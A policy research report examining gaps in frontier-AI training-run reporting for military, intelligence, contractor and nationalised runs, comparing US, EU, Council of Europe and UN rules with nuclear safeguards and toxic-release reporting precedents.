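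The FRONTIER Act might cover military adaptations of existing models, which the Commerce rule would have missed because it measured each run separately. The bill adds up the original training and any later fine-tuning or other substantial modification that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". Suppose a defence contractor takes a downloadable model that someone else trained with 2 × 10^26 FLOP and adds 4 × 10^22 FLOP of training on military documents. The text could mean that the contractor has trained a frontier model, because the total is above the threshold, or that only the contractor's own computing counts, and that is 1/2,500 of the threshold. Drafters who wanted a registry to include adaptations could settle the question in one sentence.

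*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three newer proposals, none of which had become law by 4 December 2026. Trahan's revision of the FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte no longer formally sponsors, sets no binding federal safety standards. The July version would have overridden similar state laws (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *Section-by-Section Summary*), but the revision drops that provision. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before both internal and external use.

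The MONITOR Act's licence would begin at release, so it would miss a model that an agency keeps to itself. The SAFE AI draft would begin earlier, at internal use, which would suit an agency better, but its sponsors present it as a law for industry. Their announcement, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), refers to "frontier labs" and companies but not to government developers. The White House is also focusing on industry, though without a statute. Hashim and colleagues report that its Super Intelligence Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors.

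### The seven kinds of run compared

The table below applies the rules with published definitions to the seven kinds of run. It assumes that each run exceeds 10^26 FLOP and takes place in the United States. "Covered" means that the developer has at least one duty. Under the state laws and the FRONTIER Act, the developer's duties need not include giving notice of the run.

| Kind of run | Commerce rule (2024) | SB 53 and RAISE Act | FRONTIER Act (July 2026) | Main reason |
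|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary commercial run | Covered | Covered | Covered | A company trains the model for sale |
| Commercial run under a defence contract | Covered | Covered, with secrets withheld | Covered, with some reports going only to Commerce | The company is still the developer, but secrecy limits what it can disclose |
| Run by a state-owned company | Covered | Probably covered | Covered if it operates in commerce | It has the legal form of a company |
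| University run on a public supercomputer | Covered | Doubtful for public universities; New York exempts academic research | Lowest tier at most | Universities are organised bodies but rarely sell models or spend $1 billion on AI |
| Run at a contractor-operated laboratory | Covered by the wording, perhaps not by intention | Probably not covered | Doubtful; lowest tier at most | A private body trains the model, but for the government and on its property |
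| In-house military or intelligence run | Probably not covered | Not covered | Probably not covered | No private body trains the model |
| Nationalised project | Depends on the form of the takeover | Depends on the form of the takeover | Depends on the form of the takeover | The duty lasts only while a company remains the developer |

The abandoned Commerce rule had the widest coverage, mainly because it had no revenue test and explicitly included not-for-profit bodies. But its wording almost certainly did not cover the armed forces.

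The gaps are even wider for foreign governments. Researchers linked to China's army adapted ChatBIT in China, so no US rule would have applied to it. National laws modelled on SB 53 could cover ordinary companies around the world and still leave out every defence ministry.

### Four causes of a gap

The gaps come from the definition of who must report, revenue tests, secrecy, and the limits on what a US state may regulate. These causes are separate, so correcting one leaves the others in place.

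A duty on "persons" or "companies" leaves out government agencies by default. A broader word such as "entity" may not cover them either, because courts presume that general words do not bind the government. Drafters would have to name federal agencies and the armed forces in the text. The US register of toxic releases at first had the same gap. Some laws, such as the EU's AI Act, expressly exclude military activity, but the American rules mostly reach the same result without mentioning defence.

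Legislators use revenue tests to spare start-ups and universities. Revenue is a reasonable proxy for a company's ability to pay for compliance, but the tests do not fit an agency that has none. Contractors are less clear-cut. The company that runs Lawrence Livermore receives well over $2 billion a year from the government, nearly all to cover the laboratory's costs, and someone would have to decide whether that counts as revenue. By contrast, a start-up whose only customer was an intelligence agency would have ordinary revenue from its contract and could meet the threshold. A registry could avoid the problem by using the size of the run as its only test, as the Commerce rule did.

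**Classified contracts.** A company training a model under a classified contract falls within the definition and passes any revenue test, but it is not allowed to disclose the run. A US contractor commits a crime if it gives classified information to someone without clearance, and many of an international registry's staff would lack US clearance. If the registry required a report that national law forbade, the company would obey national law.

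The FRONTIER Act shows how far a domestic law can get around national security secrecy. A developer that deploys a model under a confidentiality obligation for national security reasons may delay publishing its report if it sends the report to the Commerce Department by the time of deployment. A developer may also redact parts of what it publishes to protect national security, but it must give Commerce a complete copy and explain what kind of redactions it made, so the public can see that something is missing.

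This works because the recipient belongs to the same government that classified the information. A company reporting to a foreign recipient could include only what its government had agreed to release, so the government would decide what the entry contained even if the company submitted it. The government would also be well placed to submit the entry itself. The Pentagon, for example, stations staff inside contractors' factories to oversee work as it happens, according to the policy paper *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026).

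**The limits of state law.** Under the US Constitution, a state cannot regulate the federal government's own operations unless Congress allows it. In 1988, the Supreme Court applied this rule to a uranium plant in Ohio that the government owned and a private contractor ran. It held that such a plant is shielded from direct state regulation unless Congress has clearly authorised that regulation, as it had in that case. El Capitan is at a federal site in California that a contractor runs. If the laboratory trained a model above 10^26 FLOP there, California would struggle to apply SB 53 to it, however the act defined a "person".

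Despite the doctrine, states can usually apply general laws to federal contractors as long as they do not single them out or control the federal work itself, so signing a defence contract does not exempt OpenAI from SB 53. An international registry would deal with national governments, which the doctrine does not restrict. The doctrine matters now because all the frontier AI laws that US legislators have enacted are state laws. Until Congress acts, these laws cannot reach a federal agency's in-house run.

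### A company nationalised midway through a run

The 90-day run described earlier uses 50,000 H100-equivalents at 40% of peak. If the government took it over on day 45, the company and the agency that finished the training would each use 7.8 × 10^25 FLOP. The finished model would have taken 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP, but neither owner would have carried out 10^26, so a rule that counted only what each developer had already done would miss the run.

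The American drafters mostly avoided this problem, perhaps without thinking of nationalisation. Under the Commerce rule, the company would have had to give notice before it started training, because the duty covered planned runs. SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act cover anyone who has begun training a model of the required size, so they would apply to the company from the first day.

What happens on day 46 depends on how the government takes over. Three ways seem plausible.

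If the government buys the company's shares but leaves the company in existence, the duty continues because the same legal entity is still training the model. Under the FRONTIER Act, the company would also have to update its registration when the information in it changed materially. A privately held company must list everyone who owns 5% or more, but a publicly traded one need only list owners of at least 50%. A government could therefore hold a large minority stake in a publicly traded company without being named in the register.

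The government might instead leave the company private and direct its work through a compulsory contract. The company would still formally be the developer, but if officials classified the project, the company could publicly report only what the government allowed.

The government might instead move the chips, the staff and the half-trained model into an agency. This is the case in which firm-based reporting fails, because the company has nothing left to report and the agency is not a company. The FRONTIER Act requires a large developer to renew its registration by the date on which it transfers a frontier model to a new owner, which would leave a useful record. But on day 45 the model has had only 7.8 × 10^25 FLOP of training, so it may not yet be a frontier model, and the transfer might not trigger the renewal requirement.

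The Commerce rule would have left a better record. A company that had given notice of a run, and then had none to report, would have had to confirm this each quarter for seven quarters. If one of the world's largest developers reported a run and then confirmed for nearly two years that it had none to report, that would be good evidence that something had happened, but it would give no information about the agency's next run.

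Revenue tests also add a delay if the company survives as a legal entity but stops selling anything. The FRONTIER Act's test covers the previous 36 months, so a company with large earnings before the takeover could stay in its tier for almost three years. SB 53's test covers only the previous calendar year, so the company would leave the large tier after one full calendar year without sales. It would still be a frontier developer, but most of the important duties would no longer apply.

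If the Commerce Secretary had used the FRONTIER Act's emergency power to suspend work on a dangerous model before the developer changed owners, the order would also bind the developer's successors. A successor could in principle be a government agency, but the Commerce Department would then be trying to enforce the order against another department, and the president could settle the matter privately.

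### What sellers and buyers could reveal

However, governments buy most of their AI from companies, so reports by companies would reveal much of what governments are doing even if no ministry filed one. This argument is strongest for finished models, such as the chatbots on GenAI.mil. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* puts the Pentagon's spending on quickly adopting commercial AI at nearly $200 million in 2025, but gives no breakdown. The total is about a third of the price of the El Capitan supercomputer.

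A registry could strengthen this effect by putting a duty on buyers. A national registry proposal published by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace in 2023 would have made it unlawful to use an unregistered model. If that ban applied to public bodies, a defence ministry could not buy an unregistered model, and developers that kept a run secret would lose one of their largest customers. The ban would be much weaker against a model the ministry had trained itself, because no outside buyer could refuse it and the ministry would have to report its own breach.

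A cloud company that rents out chips for a training run knows enough to set an upper limit on the run's size. Amazon, for example, knew who rented the chips for Falcon, how many they rented and for how long. But the rules above put duties on developers, and renting out chips does not make a cloud company the developer of its customers' models. A registry would need a separate duty on cloud companies, and the secrecy law that stops contractors from reporting would also apply to cloud companies with classified customers.

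Chip sellers could help a registry identify machines that a government owns, because a 90-day reportable run needs 32,000 or so H100-equivalents, and an order that large is hard for anyone to place unnoticed. But sellers do not always know where their chips end up. In December 2026 members of Congress questioned Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, about chips allegedly diverted to China through the company Megaspeed. Huang said he had been unaware of it, Hashim and colleagues report, and Senator Elizabeth Warren challenged his earlier statement that Nvidia had "counted every one". If the leading seller can lose track of its chips in a commercial deal, a registry should not rely on its sales records to show everything that a state buys through intermediaries.

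Sales records also show how much computing capacity a buyer has, but not whether it is used for training. A ministry with 40,000 H100-equivalents might be training a model, running one it bought, or simulating the weather. The records would justify asking which, but only the ministry could answer fully.

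## Why do AI laws and agreements exempt national security, and how far do the exemptions reach?

Requiring states to declare their own training runs would fill most of the gaps in company reports if the requirement covered armed forces and intelligence agencies. Existing AI laws and agreements give little reason to expect that it would. The EU's AI Act, the Council of Europe's convention on AI and the UN's new AI bodies all leave out military AI, and the two European texts also exempt national security. If a registry treaty copied the EU's exemption, states might declare fewer defence runs than companies would have reported.

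### The EU's exclusion and the word "exclusively"

The AI Act defines "provider" more broadly than the American rules do, because it includes public authorities and agencies, but Article 2(3) then exempts much of the state's activity. As quoted in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2*, the Act does not apply to AI systems that anyone sells, puts into service or uses "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", whether a ministry or a company does the work. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended other parts of Article 2 in July 2026 but left this paragraph unchanged.

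"Exclusively" matters most when a system has several uses. The Act's preamble, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 24*, covers the likely cases:

- If a company sells a system to both armies and hospitals, the company must comply with the Act, but the armies' use of the system is exempt.
- If an army adopts a civilian system, with or without changes, the army's use is exempt.
- If the police or a relief agency uses a military system, even temporarily, the new user must make sure that the system complies.

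The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL, 2022) complained that a draft did not make clear whether private developers were exempt when they built a military system without a government order. The adopted text exempts them, as long as they sell the system only for military use.

The duty to report a large model has a separate trigger. Under Article 52 of the EU AI Act, the provider of a general-purpose model must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model's training reaching 10^25 FLOP, or of learning that it will, so the duty could arise before the run ends. But the Act covers providers of general-purpose models only if they place them on the market (INNOQ, *Article 2*). For finished AI systems, it also covers "putting into service", which includes supplying a system for one's own use, but it has no equivalent provision for models.

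A European defence ministry that trained a large model and kept it in its own data centre would therefore have nothing to notify, even without the military exclusion. The EU threshold is low enough that the ministry could cross it without an exceptional computer. However, the preamble exempts models used for purely internal processes only if, among other conditions, they do not affect people's rights. An intelligence agency that used its model to sort private messages might fail that condition and would then need the exclusion in Article 2(3).

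The exclusion may have a small gap, because it refers to "AI systems" and the Act treats general-purpose models separately. A company that sold a large model only to European armies would still be placing a model on the market, so it arguably must notify the Commission. Its customers would probably reply that this interferes with their powers over national security, which the same paragraph of the Act protects.

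### Defence and national security in the Council of Europe convention

The Council of Europe (2024), a human-rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, opened an AI convention for signature in Vilnius. The convention applies to public authorities and to private actors working on their behalf, so it would cover a contractor-operated laboratory, which some of the American definitions leave unclear. Article 3 makes three exemptions.

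The article exempts defence more fully than national security. Matters of national defence "do not fall within the scope" of the convention. For activities that protect its national security, a state "shall not be required to apply" the convention, so a government may choose to apply it to its intelligence services. Even if it does not, under the article those services are still expected to follow international law, including human-rights law, and to respect democratic institutions. The convention offers no such choice for the army and sets no conditions on it, although other international law still applies.

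The drafters of the AI convention took its defence wording from the Statute of the Council of Europe, which keeps national defence out of the organisation's work, according to the explanatory report published with the convention (Council of Europe, 2024). The Statute does not exclude national security, which the European Convention on Human Rights covers, according to the same report. The negotiating states therefore had to exempt defence but could choose whether to exempt national security.

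Summaries of the treaty often omit this difference. The European Commission (2025) describes national-security activities as excluded from the convention's scope, and Opinio Juris' *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024) calls the clause a "blanket exemption". For a registry, these descriptions would be mostly right, since a government that need not declare an intelligence training run probably won't. But the optional wording would let a willing government declare one without an amendment to the treaty.

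Article 3 also exempts research and development on systems "not yet made available for use", unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. Training nearly always happens before anyone can use the model, so this clause could exempt even a commercial run while it is under way. According to the explanatory report, once a system becomes available, its design and development should in principle comply too. If a registry had the same clause, most runs would be reported only after they had finished.

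### The UN's separate civilian and military processes

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts and an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Its resolution, *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025), limits both to "the non-military domain".

The limit became stricter during the negotiations. The second draft of the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities* (2025) described only an earlier agreement, the Global Digital Compact, as non-military. The third draft focused the resolution itself on non-military AI. The fourth draft, of 17 July 2025, and the adopted text also restrict what the panel and the Dialogue may do.

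Neither body could run even a civilian registry under its present mandate. The panel summarises existing research once a year and may not prescribe policy, and the Dialogue meets for up to two days a year. The Assembly may reconsider their terms at its 82nd session, which begins in September 2027. A newer UN draft resolution has the same limit, covering only non-military AI. A committee approved it in November 2026 by 79 votes to 57, over American and European objections, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026). Russia proposed the draft, and Коммерсантъ's *Зампостпреда при ООН* (2026) also reports that it leaves out military uses.

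A separate UN process deals with military AI, under resolutions that South Korea and the Netherlands sponsor. The 2024 resolution, the UN General Assembly's *Artificial intelligence in the military domain*, leaves out civilian AI but covers the whole life of a military AI capability, including its development, so it could include a military training run. Member states met in Geneva from 15 to 17 June 2026. *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (Klare, 2026) describes this as the first such meeting under UN auspices. According to the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs, the meeting's mandate was to exchange views and produce a factual summary, so no state had to report anything.

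A third resolution followed in 2026, according to the Korean government's *UN to use Seoul-led resolution on AI in military for third year* (2026). In *AI in the Military Domain* (2026), the Geneva Centre for Security Policy thinks the June meeting could lead to a more permanent forum but expects the great powers' reluctance to make that difficult. Talks on autonomous weapons have gone further. The Brussels Times' *UN reaches agreement at conference on 'killer robots'* (2026) reported that 128 states agreed in November 2026 to start drafting an international instrument. It will concern weapons, not model training.

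A general-purpose model does not fit this division well. If a state laboratory trained a model for both medical research and weapons design, the civilian bodies could discuss its medical uses and states could discuss its weapons uses in the military process, but neither forum could require the state to declare the training run.

### Similar exemptions in other countries

*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) mentions that exclusions comparable to the EU's recur across the jurisdictions it studies. These range from Kenya to Japan and include the EU, but not the United States or China. The paper gives no count, because the remark is there to explain why the study leaves out defence and national security.

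Their other reason for leaving out defence is that governments often do not publish their defence rules, so someone who finds none cannot tell whether any exist. For civilian AI, the team recorded a "confirmed absence" only after a full search of official sources, and asked an outside expert to look for anything it had missed. A search of public sources could not justify the same finding for defence. A registry would face this problem whenever a state declared no military runs, because a state that had none and a state that had exempted all of them would file the same blank return. The registry could reduce this ambiguity by requiring each state to say whether it had used the exemption, though some governments would regard even that answer as secret.

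### Why governments want exemptions

Secrecy is the most obvious reason for the exemptions. If a weapons laboratory declared a 90-day run of 10^26 FLOP, rivals would learn roughly how much computing power it had and when to expect a new model. Listing a site could also help someone attack it, as McKernon and colleagues warned. These are good reasons to withhold a location or an exact size, but weaker reasons to omit the whole run, because an entry need not include an address and satellites can see a large data centre anyway.

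Some exemptions also exist because the organisation that wrote the rules has limited legal powers. Under the EU's founding treaty, national security remains the sole responsibility of each member state, and the Council of Europe's Statute excludes defence from the Council's remit. According to the AI Act's preamble, public international law is also a more suitable framework for regulating lethal force. By contrast, the UN Charter lets the General Assembly consider disarmament and the regulation of armaments, so the limit on its AI panel was a political choice. States that founded a registry by a new treaty could give it any powers they agreed on.

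The strongest reason for the exemptions is probably the need to win signatures. SecurityWeek's *The AI Convention* describes the European convention's exemptions as the usual ones needed to satisfy several nations, and the United States and Israel were among the non-members that helped to negotiate it. UN votes give some support to this view. The General Assembly adopted its resolution on non-military AI without a vote. It adopted the one on military AI in December 2025 by 167 votes to 5, according to the United Nations. The United States and Russia both voted against it, although its main practical step was a few days of informal talks.

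Leaving out the military does not guarantee agreement, though. The United States also objected to the non-military draft of November 2026, so a registry could give up its military entries and still fail to attract a major power.

### Objections and the best replies to them

**One model can serve both civil and military uses.** A missile-guidance program has a military purpose from the start, but a general-purpose model can do thousands of jobs, and its developer may not know during training which ones it will be used for. The Atlantic Council's *Second-order impacts of civil artificial intelligence regulation on defense* concludes that the boundaries of military exemptions can at best be "porous" for such technology.

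A company that sells the same AI system to military and civilian customers must comply with the EU AI Act, whatever the military customers do with it. This rule works well for products but less well for training runs, because a run can't be divided into civilian and military parts. The state would also have to classify the run at the start, when it knows only how it intends to use the model. If the model later moved into civilian use, the run might be added to the registry years after it had ended.

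**Each state judges its own national security claims.** Plixavra Vogiatzoglou points out in *The AI Act National Security Exception* (Verfassungsblog, 2024) that EU countries have no common definition of national security, and cites the Pegasus spyware scandal as a bad precedent of governments using national security to avoid EU oversight.

Courts can limit security exceptions, and the EU's Court of Justice interprets them strictly. In 2020 it defined national security in terms of the state's essential functions and society's fundamental interests, and held that the exception covers only purely governmental activity. The AI Act also exempts private suppliers, which Vogiatzoglou thinks arguably conflicts with that case law. An international registry would probably have no court with similar authority over governments. A state would also be reluctant to show foreign judges its evidence for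 keeping a training run secret.

**Governments may relabel projects.** The same Verfassungsblog article argues that companies would probably gain little by presenting their systems as national-security products. A supplier with both civilian and national-security customers would need one version that complied with the Act and another that did not, and many of the Act's requirements are basic.

That reply is persuasive for companies, but a ministry has no civilian sales to lose, so it could call a scientific model a security project with almost no penalty. The US government's Genesis Mission already serves both science and national security, so officials could truthfully describe some of its training either way. A project with published scientific aims would have trouble meeting the "exclusively" test, but the test would help only if others knew that the project existed.

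### Four types of exemption

An exemption can depend on the actor, the purpose, the site or the type of information. The treaty drafters' choice among these would determine how many training runs a state could leave out of the registry.

- **By actor:** Named bodies, such as the armed forces and intelligence agencies, need not declare anything they train. Outsiders can check who is on the list, but a government can move a project to a listed body.
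- **By purpose:** A run for defence or national security is exempt whoever carries it out. This is the EU's approach. It lets civilian work at a defence laboratory stay in the registry, but it depends on an intention that outsiders can rarely check.
- **By site:** Everything inside certain boundaries is exempt. Inspectors can check the boundaries, but a government can put a civilian project or a very large new computer inside them. Nuclear agreements provide precedents for excluding sites and purposes.
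- **By type of information:** The state declares every run but may withhold certain facts, such as the location or the training data. The FRONTIER Act's rules on redaction use the same idea.

The table compares company reporting with state declarations under the exemptions that can remove whole training runs. It assumes that governments declare everything they are required to.

| Kind of run | Firm-based reporting | State-based, exempt by actor | State-based, exempt by purpose | State-based, exempt by site |
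|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary commercial run | Recorded | Recorded | Recorded | Recorded |
| Commercial run under a defence contract | Recorded if secrecy law allows | Recorded | Missing if only for defence | Missing if on an exempt site |
| Run by a state-owned company | Recorded | Recorded unless the company is listed | Missing if only for defence | Missing if on an exempt site |
| University run on a public supercomputer | Doubtful | Recorded | Recorded if the research is civilian | Missing if on an exempt site |
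| Run at a contractor-operated laboratory | Doubtful | Recorded unless the laboratory is listed | Missing if only for weapons work | Missing if the laboratory is an exempt site |
| In-house military or intelligence run | Missing | Missing | Missing | Missing if on an exempt site |
| Nationalised project | Missing once an agency takes over | Depends on the agency | Missing if the state gives it only a security purpose | Depends on where the computers are |

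An exemption based on purpose excludes all in-house military training runs, as does a definition that covers only companies. The exemption can also exclude runs under defence contracts, which company reporting might otherwise have recorded.

Suppose a country carries out ten reportable runs in a year. Six are ordinary commercial runs, two are by companies working only for the defence ministry, and two are by the armed forces themselves. Company reporting would record eight, if secrecy law let the contractors report. State declarations with the EU's exemption would record six. If the government then nationalised its leading developers and moved all training into a defence agency, for security purposes only, both systems could record none. If the exemption let the state withhold only information about its runs, it would still have to declare all ten, although some entries might show little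 more than that a run had taken place.

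## What happened when other reporting systems left out the military?

Older reporting systems have left out the military in at least three ways, with very different results. Nuclear inspectors may stop tracking the fuel a state puts in a submarine, but the state has to tell them first, so they have learned a fair amount about the programmes involved. The US register of toxic releases left federal agencies out of its definition of who had to report, and for its first seven years nobody could tell from the register how much was missing. Countries are supposed to include most of their armed forces' domestic emissions in their climate reports, but readers often cannot separate them from other emissions.

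### The nuclear rule for submarine fuel

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 recognises five nuclear-weapon states: the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. All other members promise not to make nuclear weapons. Each also signs a safeguards agreement, under which it keeps accounts of its uranium and plutonium, and International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspectors check those accounts with their own measurements. These agreements follow the model in INFCIRC/153, a 1972 IAEA document.

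The model agreement puts the duty on the state, whoever runs the reactor or the laboratory. It covers all peaceful nuclear activities on the state's territory, under its jurisdiction or "carried out under its control anywhere". A registry treaty with the same wording would cover a ministry that rented chips abroad, as Abu Dhabi's institute may have done for Falcon.

A submarine reactor is military, but it isn't a bomb. The treaty bans only explosive uses, as VCDNP (2023), a Vienna research centre on non-proliferation, explains. The IAEA committee that negotiated the model agreement therefore started from a draft that already allowed for nuclear material in other military uses. The result was paragraph 14, which works as follows:

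1. The state tells the IAEA about the planned activity. It must make clear that it has not already promised to use this material only for peaceful purposes, and that the material will not go into a weapon while it is outside safeguards.
2. The state and the IAEA make an arrangement that identifies, as far as possible, the period or circumstances in which safeguards will not apply.
3. While the material is outside safeguards, the state keeps the IAEA informed of the total quantity and composition of all such material in the country, and of any exports.
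4. Safeguards apply again as soon as the material returns to peaceful use.

The IAEA must agree to the arrangement, but only on matters such as timing, procedure and reporting. The agreement "shall not involve any approval or classified knowledge of the military activity". The agency cannot refuse because it objects to the submarine, or demand to know how the reactor works. It learns how much material is outside safeguards, how enriched it is and roughly how long it will stay there. It generally may not publish this information, although it can give specific information to its Board of Governors, the group of member states that oversees it.

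Tariq Rauf, a former IAEA official, thinks this is far too little. In *Addressing the Challenges of Nuclear Submarine Proliferation* (2026), he calls the paragraph a loophole and expects the Australian, Brazilian and South Korean programmes to take several thousand kilograms of enriched uranium, some of it weapon-grade, out of safeguards. The IAEA assumes that 25 kg of highly enriched uranium is enough for one weapon, so a tonne is enough for 40. Rauf's other main worry is that inspectors who stop following the material lose their continuous record of it, which makes it harder to show later that none went missing.

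Britain replied to criticism of this kind on behalf of AUKUS, the three-country partnership that will supply Australia's submarines. According to the Foreign, Commonwealth & Development Office's *UK Right of Reply on behalf of AUKUS partners IAEA September 2026* (2026), the treaty's drafters foresaw naval propulsion, and the IAEA's model agreement has a specific provision that enables it. This seems historically right, but it doesn't answer Rauf's point about the missing record, because the gap exists whether or not the drafters intended it.

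The gap is fairly well marked, though. The country described earlier carries out ten reportable training runs in a year, six commercial and four for defence. With an exemption like the EU's, a registry would show only the six commercial runs. With a rule like paragraph 14, it would also show the total computing used in the exempt runs. If each of the four took 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP, that total would be 6.4 × 10^26. The registry's staff would not know how many exempt runs there were or which agency carried them out, but they would notice if the total tripled the following year.

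Registry inspectors would have less reason to believe a state's claim that a training run was military and therefore exempt than the IAEA has to believe a similar claim about submarine fuel. Uranium normally enters the IAEA's accounts long before it reaches a submarine, so inspectors can check the amount when it leaves those accounts. Nobody keeps international accounts of computing. A ministry can also switch the same chips from weather forecasting to an exempt training run and back within a day, which would be hard to do with the fuel in a reactor.

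### The Australian and Brazilian submarines

More than fifty years after the IAEA settled the wording, no state has completed an arrangement under paragraph 14. Australia is negotiating one and Brazil is negotiating a close equivalent, and Brazil's talks have reportedly made more initial progress, according to Rauf. Australia told the IAEA in September 2021 that it would seek nuclear-powered submarines with British and American help, and it expects to acquire them from the early 2030s, according to the Australian Embassy and Permanent Mission, Vienna (2025).

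The IAEA has already seen quite a lot of Australia's preparations for nuclear-powered submarines. Its *Naval nuclear propulsion* (2024) reports that in November 2021 the agency reminded the government that it must supply early design information for any new nuclear facility as soon as it decides to build one. Australia sent the first designs in March 2023. Two months later, inspectors visited the naval base that will maintain the submarines and checked the site where Australia plans to build its own submarines. Since then they have taken environmental samples and studied satellite pictures. Australia also told the agency about a new defence precinct at the Henderson shipyard before announcing it to the public.

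The reactors will arrive as complete welded units with enough fuel for the life of the submarine. Australia has promised not to enrich uranium, reprocess fuel or open the reactor cores. Rauf asks whether a later government could reverse those promises. It could, but doing so would be difficult and others would notice.

The arrangement is unfinished. In June 2026 the Australian Embassy and Permanent Mission in Vienna reported that consultations were continuing, after further talks in Australia in March. China has repeatedly put the matter on the Board's agenda and disputes the transfer's legitimacy. In a September statement, Britain promised that the finished arrangement would come to the Board "for appropriate action" and rejected the suggestion that the Board would be bypassed. Neither assurance makes clear whether the Board must approve the arrangement or can only take note of it.

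Brazil is designing its own submarine and will make the fuel at home, in plants already under safeguards. Brazil and Argentina have a joint agreement with the IAEA and ABACC, their shared inspection body. Article 13 of that agreement explicitly mentions submarines and their prototypes and provides for "special procedures", whereas paragraph 14 refers to the non-application of safeguards, a difference that may matter. According to the IAEA's companion report on Brazil, *Naval nuclear propulsion* (2024), the agency aims to be able to conclude credibly that no fuel under the special procedures has gone into weapons.

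Brazil proposed its procedures in May 2022, and the agency answered with its own outline that autumn. Much of the work since then has concerned a prototype reactor on land. Inspectors visit during construction to compare the building with the declared design, and in September 2024 they tested a procedure for doing this without seeing what Brazil considers sensitive. Shimizu (2025) said in *Statement by Minister SHIMIZU Chitaru at the IAEA Board of Governors Meeting* that the two sides had sped up their talks by November 2025. In September 2026, Petronotícias reported in *A NUCLEP DÁ UM PASSO A FRENTE PARA A CONSTRUÇÃO DO SUBMARINO* that the state company Nuclep had finished its work on a trial section of the submarine's hull, which the builders make to test their materials and welding before starting the real one.

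After the press reported in March 2024 that France would keep helping Brazil with the submarine, the IAEA asked France for any information it had a duty to report. France replied that it had been working on the non-nuclear parts since 2008. When every state has a duty to report, a supplier's declaration can reveal something its customer has left out. A training registry could reveal similar omissions if states declared the computing power they rented to foreign governments.

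South Korea joined the other two in 2025. In February 2026 Rauf found no sign that it had officially informed the IAEA, and he recalled that the agency had once found it conducting undeclared enrichment and plutonium experiments. After a visit in April, Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, wrote to Seoul that it had a duty to supply information about the submarines. The government briefed the agency in June. By September it had formally asked to start talks on an arrangement, according to The Korea Times' *IAEA says Korea notifies intent to consult on safeguards arrangement* (2026). In November the agency's first report on the programme expressed satisfaction with South Korea's co-operation, according to a foreign ministry official quoted by the Korean news site Pressian (2026). The talks will continue in 2027.

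All three programmes now come up regularly before other governments, even though the activities are exempt from inspection. The IAEA issued reports on Australia in September 2022, May 2023 and November 2024, and the Australian Embassy and Permanent Mission, Vienna (2026), counted a fourth by March 2026. Each country had its own agenda item at the November 2026 Board meeting, according to the mission's *IAEA Board of Governors 2026* (2026).

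Most of the visits and designs came from duties outside Paragraph 14, such as the rule on new facilities, and from extra access that Australia offered voluntarily. A state that did the minimum would show much less. The process is also slow. Australia and the IAEA have been discussing the programme for five years, long enough for twenty consecutive 90-day training runs. A registry could not negotiate an arrangement for each exempt run, so its treaty would have to contain the terms from the start.

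### Easier terms for the nuclear-weapon states

The NPT does not require inspections in the states with the largest military nuclear programmes. Non-nuclear-weapon states have undertaken to accept safeguards on all their peaceful nuclear activities, according to the preamble to the UK's safeguards agreement with the IAEA (UK government, 2018). The five nuclear-weapon states have not, but each has made a voluntary offer that lets the IAEA inspect some of its civilian material or plants.

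President Johnson announced the American offer in 1967, largely to reassure countries such as West Germany and Japan. Their nuclear industries were about to accept inspections, and they feared a disadvantage against American competitors that were not inspected. The offer was mainly meant to make trade fair. It could hardly have been meant to detect a secret bomb programme, since the United States could lawfully make as many bombs as it liked.

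Under the resulting agreement, in force since 1980, the United States gives the IAEA a list of eligible facilities and the agency chooses which to inspect. The list excludes facilities associated with activities of direct national-security significance, and the United States can remove others from it. The agency has inspected only a few of the listed facilities, because it has little money to spend on countries that are allowed to have nuclear weapons.

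The United States later accepted an Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors more information and wider access, including declarations about some research. Most countries signed the standard text. The American version, in force since 2009, excludes any case in which applying it would give the IAEA access to "activities with direct national security significance to the United States", or to related places and information. The United States alone decides which activities those are. It doesn't have to tell the IAEA each time it uses the exclusion, so the IAEA can't tell an excluded activity from one that doesn't exist.

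Britain has been more open about a similar right to withdraw material from safeguards for national-security reasons. It must give notice when it does so. After a defence review in 1998, the government also promised to withdraw only small quantities unsuitable for explosives and to publish the details. A state with nuclear weapons can evidently announce that it has used an exemption.

The American version of this problem would be severe for a training registry. In the 2025 dataset of Pilz and colleagues, the United States had about 75% of the world's AI supercomputer performance and China about 15%. Both might make voluntary terms a condition of joining. If the registry agreed, countries with about nine-tenths of the computing power in the dataset could leave out whatever they wished. Other countries, such as Switzerland, would still have to declare their university runs in full.

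The NPT's drafters accepted such a division because the treaty already gave the five states a different legal status. An AI treaty would not start from a difference in status, so smaller states would have less reason to agree.

### The US register of toxic releases

The closest precedent for a registry to which only companies report is the US Toxics Release Inventory, a public database of the poisonous chemicals that factories release or send away as waste. Congress created it in 1986, two years after a gas leak at a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. A smaller leak in West Virginia in 1985 had shown Americans how little they knew about the chemicals at plants near their homes.

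A plant had to report each year if it belonged to a manufacturing industry, had the equivalent of at least ten full-time employees, and made or used more than a set amount of a listed chemical. For most chemicals that a plant used but did not make or process, that amount was 10,000 pounds (about 4.5 tonnes) a year.

The law required a facility's owner or operator to report, and only a "person" could be one. It defined "person" to include individuals, companies, associations, states, cities and even government-owned corporations, but not the United States itself. SB 53 and the 2024 Commerce rule have much the same gap.

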